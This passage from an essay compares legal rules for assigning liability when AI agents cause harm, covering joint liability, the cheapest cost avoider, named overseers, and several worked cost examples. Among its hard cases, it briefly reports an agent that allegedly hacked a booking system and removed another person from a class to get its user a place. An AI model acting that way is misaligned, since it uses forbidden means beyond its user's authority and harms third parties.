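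The joint-liability rule settles who pays and gives each party a reason to watch the agent, but it doesn't require any of them to do so. The named-overseer rule assigns that job but doesn't settle who pays.

### One part each, or one firm for everything?

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct, and assigns liability for a failure to whoever controls the layer that failed. On this view, calling a firm an agent's owner doesn't make it responsible for layers it can't control. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public about AI accountability, many commenters similarly wanted responsibility to follow each party's role, according to its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024).

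The own-part rule is fair in that nobody answers for something they couldn't have changed. But if a loose model and a vague instruction cause late refunds only when combined, the rule gives neither company the job of checking for that. Even a diligent provider would miss some of these problems because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, certain risks arise only once a firm connects the model to particular tools.

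The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, preferred the deploying-firm rule. It told NTIA that regulators should focus on the organisations that operate AI, because those organisations make the most important decisions about how AI affects society. Britain's consumer regulator and American bank regulators already apply versions of this rule. Its main advantage is that an injured customer knows whom to ask.

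An online essay, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further, proposing that whoever runs a model be liable for its actions without proof of fault. If Google runs another company's model on its own hardware, Google would be liable for what the model does. But "whoever runs it" is ambiguous when control is divided. The provider runs the model the retailer uses, and the retailer runs the loop, so the essay's example suggests that the provider would be liable.

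The deploying-firm rule works badly for faults in the model itself. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that repeats sensitive training data. The company that trained the model can limit this more reliably than the firms using it can by each adding overlapping safeguards. Under the deploying-firm rule, a thousand retailers might each pay for a filter without being able to repair the model.

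### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that accident law should, besides doing justice, minimise the total cost of accidents. That total includes the costs of harm, precautions, insurance and running the legal system (Schäfer and Schönenberger 1998). Preventing every accident would therefore be a mistake, since some precautions cost more than the harm they avoid. Economists call the party that can avoid a harm most cheaply the *cheapest cost avoider*. If the loss falls on that party, it has a reason to take the precaution.

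American courts already had a related test for carelessness, which the judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. A person is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. A $100 lock is worth buying against a one-in-ten chance of losing $5,000, because the expected loss is $500. It is not worth buying against a one-in-a-thousand chance, which comes to $5.

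Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) argued in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* that courts should leave this comparison of costs to the parties. A court would decide only which party was in the best position to make it and act on the result, and that party would bear the loss.

Scholars who apply the idea to AI disagree about who the cheapest avoider is. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, thinks it is generally the developer, who chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread their cost through prices. Herbosch would hold users responsible for risks they understand, as when a doctor knows a diagnostic tool's error rate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that when people break securities laws with the help of AI tools, the tools' providers are probably not the cheapest avoiders.

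Both could be right, because they discuss different harms. But this is a difficulty for a rule that is supposed to assign a duty before anyone knows which harm will occur.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) deals with this by listing tasks in advance. The agent's provider is responsible for missing logs and for actions outside the agent's authorisation. The platform the agent acts on is responsible for weak login security, and the account holder is responsible for knowingly overriding warnings. Unlike CoSAI's framework, this list gives tool hosts their own duties.

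### When the answer depends on a log

Suppose the retailer's agent sometimes sends refunds to the wrong card, which costs customers an average of $20,000 a year. The model provider could spend $9,000 a year running a detector that would prevent 30 per cent of the loss. The retailer could spend $6,000 a year having a person approve unusual payments, which would prevent 80 per cent.

The approver needs the payment company's log to see which card the customer originally used. Without the log, the approval step would prevent only 25 per cent of the loss. Supplying it would cost the payment company $500.

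| Measure | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's detector | $9,000 | $6,000 | −$3,000 |
| Approval step, if the retailer already has the log | $6,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| Approval step without the log | $6,000 | $5,000 | −$1,000 |
| Approval step plus the cost of supplying the log | $6,500 | $16,000 | $9,500 |

With the log, the retailer is the cheapest overseer. Without it, both measures cost more than they save, so letting the mistakes happen is cheapest. The payment company loses nothing when a refund goes to the wrong card, so it has no reason of its own to spend the $500. If the retailer had to compensate its customers in full, it could afford to pay up to $10,000 for the log, but only if the payment company were willing to negotiate.

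Hand's test gives an odd result here. A retailer with no approval step would be careless if it could get the log but not if it couldn't, so another company's decision would determine whether the retailer had failed in its duty.

The best choice also depends on the number of customers. If the same $9,000 detector could protect ten such retailers, it would prevent $60,000 of losses and would be the best choice without the logs. Even with the logs, the ten approvers would together miss $40,000 of losses. If the detector caught 30 per cent of that, it would save another $12,000, which is more than its price. A rule that gave the duty only to the cheapest party would lose this benefit.

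### Paying the victim first

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains joint liability with a loss of $100,000. Suppose the injured customer is 1 per cent at fault, the model provider 1 per cent and the retailer 98 per cent. If each company pays only its own share, the provider owes $1,000 and the customer has to collect $98,000 from the retailer, which may be bankrupt. Under joint liability, the customer can collect all $99,000 from the provider. The provider can then claim $98,000 from the retailer, a right lawyers call recourse.

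Nguyen and colleagues also tested how people divide blame when AI is involved. They asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in two cases each, and 36 per cent put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame passed to its user or the victim instead of the company that deployed it. Part of this shift would be expected if jurors simply scaled up the remaining shares. After allowing for that, the researchers still found extra blame moving away from the company in 26 of 95 judgments.

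An AI user may have little money, so when jurors shift blame from the company to the user, the victim may receive less compensation. Joint liability would correct this, but it would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim. The mock jurors also decided alone online, and discussion in a real jury might persuade some of them not to shift blame.

The obvious objection is that a company that is only slightly at fault can have to pay almost all the damages. Nguyen and colleagues would apply the rule only to those who deployed or used AI without reasonable care, and they accept that it could still burden small companies and slow innovation.

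Joint liability is an indirect way to get someone to watch the agent. As with CoSAI's shared accountability, each company may wait for the other to act, and recourse requires evidence of who did what. Joint liability would give a payment company that was partly at fault a reason to supply the $500 log, but it doesn't address the $60,000 in late refunds, where the retailer is the only victim.

### One overseer with everyone's records

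The named-overseer rule applies Thompson's proposal for overseers across several companies. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is a partial precedent. As Interface explains, the Act moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once a vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy.

Srinivasan (2026) suggests something similar as one option for groups of agents built by different companies. The law could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears the main responsibility, unless that developer proves otherwise. Srinivasan would also require a record of every handoff between agents, including the instructions passed on and the company that built each agent.

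Naming an overseer can create a scapegoat. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. Drawing on the economist Steven Shavell, the paper argues that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party exposed to none of the loss will spend too little on preventing it.

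The named overseer should have the duty to monitor the agent but should not be the only party liable. It also needs the power to stop the agent and access to the records.

### More liability for model developers?

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in the law on harm caused by agents, especially for model developers. Some European politicians want to revisit AI liability. In Jahangir's interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawn AI liability directive and the case for a new approach. Mozilla (2025) warned that the withdrawal left businesses and consumers to deal with fragmented rules in 27 countries.

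In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a rule that builds on American negligence law. If a model does something that closely resembles a person's deliberate wrong or crime, the victim should be able to take the developer to a jury without further proof of carelessness. This would help victims who can't get the developer's logs.

Herbosch thinks existing law needs only adjustments, but some of these would also increase developers' liability. One is to treat poor training data like a manufacturing fault, for which a producer is liable even if it was careful. Another is to make a developer pay in proportion to the chance that its carelessness caused the loss, an approach taken from medical cases in which nobody can tell whether better treatment would have saved the patient. If that chance was 40 per cent and the loss was $10,000, the developer would pay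 $4,000. The two camps therefore disagree more about how much new law is needed than about who should pay.

The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* proposes reducing the role of lawsuits. AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent, and companies that took part would be protected from other claims. A florist might get generous terms and a hospital stricter ones. A reader objected that the main question is what happens to injured people who have no contract with the developer. The essay allows for clauses that compensate these people, but they would have no say in the negotiation.

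Moving liability to developers may change less than either side expects. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyses a market in which one model provider serves several competing firms. The provider may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit. But if a law merely moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, investment stays the same and the provider charges higher fees.

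New liability can raise or lower companies' investment in safety. In Tsoy's model, investment rises with the product of the margin left after unavoidable costs and the accident costs that safety work can reduce. Suppose these are 50 cents and 2 cents per sale, which gives 50 × 2 = 100. New liability that adds 1 cent of reducible costs raises the product to 50 × 3 = 150. If it also adds 20 cents of unavoidable costs, the product falls to 30 × 3 = 90, and the companies invest less.

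The model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that each firm can bargain with the provider over fees and safety work. A small retailer on standard terms cannot bargain over either.

Ramakrishnan raises a problem that matters more for oversight, which is that developers who fear lawsuits have a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks. A developer might likewise keep fewer logs if the logs could only be used against it, so greater liability could leave an overseer with fewer records to review. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law also needs to regulate developers before harm occurs, by having the government or neutral experts check how they investigate risks.

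### Four hard cases

A private user may run an agent with no firm behind it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. The user could see they had a place but might not have known how the agent got it.

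Herbosch would hold users responsible only as far as they can make informed decisions. The person who lost the place had even less influence. Herbosch's longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), describes a patient in a similar position, who doesn't know that the hospital is using AI. The publisher of the agent's software can set safe defaults for all its users, so the law could name it as overseer of those defaults, but the publisher could not watch what happened on each user's machine.

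Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no provider with logs of its calls. A retailer that ran one would hold every model call and the model's full reasoning itself, and would need fewer records from others. But nobody else could notice a problem from the calls or suspend the account. An operator as secretive as MJ Rathbun's would be even harder to trace, and a rule that makes the operator responsible is of little use until somebody finds them.

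The deploying-firm rule is especially hard on a small firm dealing with a large supplier. ACT | The App Association's *Distributing Risk in the AI Value Chain* (2025) describes a panel that discussed shifting accountability according to each party's knowledge and ability to reduce risks. This would help a small firm whose supplier hides faults it knows about. The supplier might raise its fees in response to greater liability, as in Tsoy's model, but a small retailer may prefer a slightly higher monthly bill to a rare loss that could close the business.

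Failures at the boundary between two parties are harder, because each party's system may work as its maker intended. Suppose the retailer also sells through an online marketplace, whose agent reports order dates in the American style, with 6 April as 04/06. The retailer's agent reads this as 4 June. On 20 August, it calculates the order's age as 77 days instead of 136 and refunds it.

Srinivasan points out that agents can also choose other companies' agents while they work, so the harm may come from a combination that no person selected. Without a record of the handoff, a court would have no basis for dividing the fault.

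| Rule | Private user | Open-weight model | Small firm, large supplier | Boundary failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own part | The user may not understand the part they control | Nobody but the operator can watch the model | The firm cannot check the supplier's part | Nobody has to watch the boundary |
| Deploying firm | There may be no deploying firm | An anonymous operator escapes | The firm answers for faults it can't see or repair | The firm may not know which agents took part |
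| Cheapest preventer | The user, publisher and booking site may all dispute who was cheapest | The answer changes once the developer releases the model | The supplier has the evidence about costs | The answer depends on who recorded the handoff |
| Joint liability | The victim may find only a user with no money | The developer may be exempt or out of reach | The small firm may have to pay for everyone | The companies may be unable to divide the bill |
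| Named overseer | The user has nobody to share the job with | An anonymous operator names nobody | The supplier may refuse to share records | An agent may bring in a company that never agreed |

The named-overseer rule works best for agents that firms run or buy, because a contract or a law can correct its main weakness, a supplier's refusal to share. The own-part rule can't address the date mix-up unless somebody takes charge of the boundary, which would make it a different rule. But joint liability gives customers who lose money a better way to recover it than naming an overseer does.

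Firms may also never name an overseer. A law could then make the deploying firm the overseer by default, and charge any supplier that refused to share its records for the losses those records would have prevented. In the refund example, withholding the log could cost the payment company $11,000 a year, so it would probably spend the $500 to share it.
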